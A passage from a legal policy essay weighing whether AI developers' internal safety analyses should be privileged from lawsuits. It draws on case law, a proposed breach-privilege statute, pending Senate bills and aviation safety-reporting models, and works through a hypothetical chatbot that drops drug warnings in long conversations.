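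In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit listed the conditions a company would have to meet to protect an internal review from discovery. The material must come from the company's own critical analysis, the public must have a strong interest in the free flow of such information, and discovery must be likely to reduce that flow. The company must also have expected the document to stay confidential and have kept it confidential. The court then refused to protect a ship operator's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have good reason to carry them out anyway because preventing accidents also prevents lawsuits.

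The Ninth Circuit later said that it had never recognized the privilege. Even under *Dowling*, the chatbot company would probably have to hand over its 500-conversation test, which it needed to decide whether to launch. A privilege this uncertain would do little to reassure an engineer deciding what to write.

### Protecting analysis and disclosing facts

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a statute that would make a company's response to a data breach privileged while requiring the company to disclose the facts. A breach would trigger the privilege whether or not a lawyer was involved. The privilege would cover messages among the company's technical staff, and the company could share its analysis with insurers, auditors and regulators without losing protection. Companies would not need to strengthen a privilege claim by hiring unfamiliar investigators or excluding engineers from calls.

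They also suggest a rule of evidence modeled on the one for physical repairs, under which an injured person generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the owner was negligent. The new rule would let a company fix its security without creating evidence against itself.

In exchange, the company would have to disclose more. The mildest requirement would extend existing reporting duties to all severe incidents. But a company's own report can leave out data it never collected, so Schwarcz and colleagues also describe a separate system for preserving server logs, files and other digital evidence. Plaintiffs would receive this evidence in discovery. Another requirement would be for automated tools to turn the raw data into a report that regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers can understand.

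In the chatbot case, such a law could require the developer to preserve the model, the user's conversations and all earlier test results as soon as it learns of a serious injury. The user's lawyer would get all of these. The engineers could then write freely about why the model dropped the warning and which fixes they recommend, because that analysis would be protected.

The privilege would not cover the engineer's original message, because she wrote it before anyone was hurt. Schwarcz and colleagues exclude security work done before an incident from the privilege because they found little sign in their interviews that fear of disclosure was damaging it. Nobody has published similar interviews with AI developers' staff, whose most useful warnings come before a launch.

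The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would shield AI developers from some lawsuits over errors that licensed professionals make with their products, provided the developers publish and update documents describing each model's design and limits. Doctors and lawyers would remain responsible for their own work. The bill would reward disclosure directly, but it would do so by reducing liability rather than protecting an analysis. It would not apply when an ordinary user takes a chatbot's advice.

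### Few developers and no established investigator

Removing names protects an airline pilot because thousands of others fly the same routes in the same aircraft. It would do much less to protect the chatbot engineer. If a public report described a chatbot that forgets drug warnings after a hundred messages, anyone could test the leading chatbots and work out which company the report came from. Her colleagues would then have only a few people to suspect. The neutral body could delay reports or combine several into one to protect her, but other developers would then learn about problems later or in less detail.

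The airline programs are a better model here, because they work even when the committee knows who sent a report. A developer could promise not to discipline employees for reporting honest mistakes, and a committee with an outside member could check that the developer kept its promise. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would similarly bar retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations.

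The FAA can offer to waive penalties for pilots who report safety problems because it controls their licenses. No US agency licenses AI engineers, so the government has no comparable penalty to waive. The greater risks are that an engineer's employer will punish her and that plaintiffs will sue the employer.

Aviation also has the NTSB, which Congress requires to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country. AI has no equivalent with a long record and the legal power to demand evidence. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was investigated by private groups, METR and Redwood Research. If a law protected a developer's own analysis, an independent investigator would be the obvious choice to check whether the developer had disclosed all the facts.

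### Whether protection would hide evidence from victims

The NTSB's reports show that facts and analysis can be separated. Under federal law, people who sue over an accident can use the investigators' factual reports but not the board's conclusions about the cause. They can hire an expert to draw conclusions from those facts.

That only partly answers the objection that a privilege would hide evidence from injured people, because a victim sometimes has to prove what a company knew. In the chatbot case, the prediction that "somebody is going to get hurt" is better evidence that the company consciously disregarded the danger than the fact that there was "no warning in 31 of 500 conversations." If a law protected opinions written before the launch, the user might prove negligence and still lose any chance of punitive damages.

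In the earlier model, a company that did not intend to fix a fault had an expected liability of $3 million with nothing in writing and $12 million with a written warning. Suppose injured users could see the test results but not the warning, and the results gave them a 50% chance of proving liability, with no punitive damages. The company's expected liability would be $5 million, so writing the warning would add $2 million instead of $9 million. Injured users would receive, on average, $7 million less than if they could read everything, but $2 million more than if the company had written nothing.

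Companies would also argue about whether a document counts as protected analysis. After the Workday ruling, a developer might claim that its test results are analysis if lawyers had chosen the data. A statute could prevent this by listing what must stay open, such as test results, failure rates, dates and model versions.

The list would be useful only if those records existed. Hospital staff need a chart to treat the patient, so the chart exists whether or not anyone later analyzes an error. But an AI developer can launch a model without testing long conversations. If lawmakers protected the developer's analysis without requiring it to test and keep the results, the injured user could have a right to the facts and find that nobody had recorded any.
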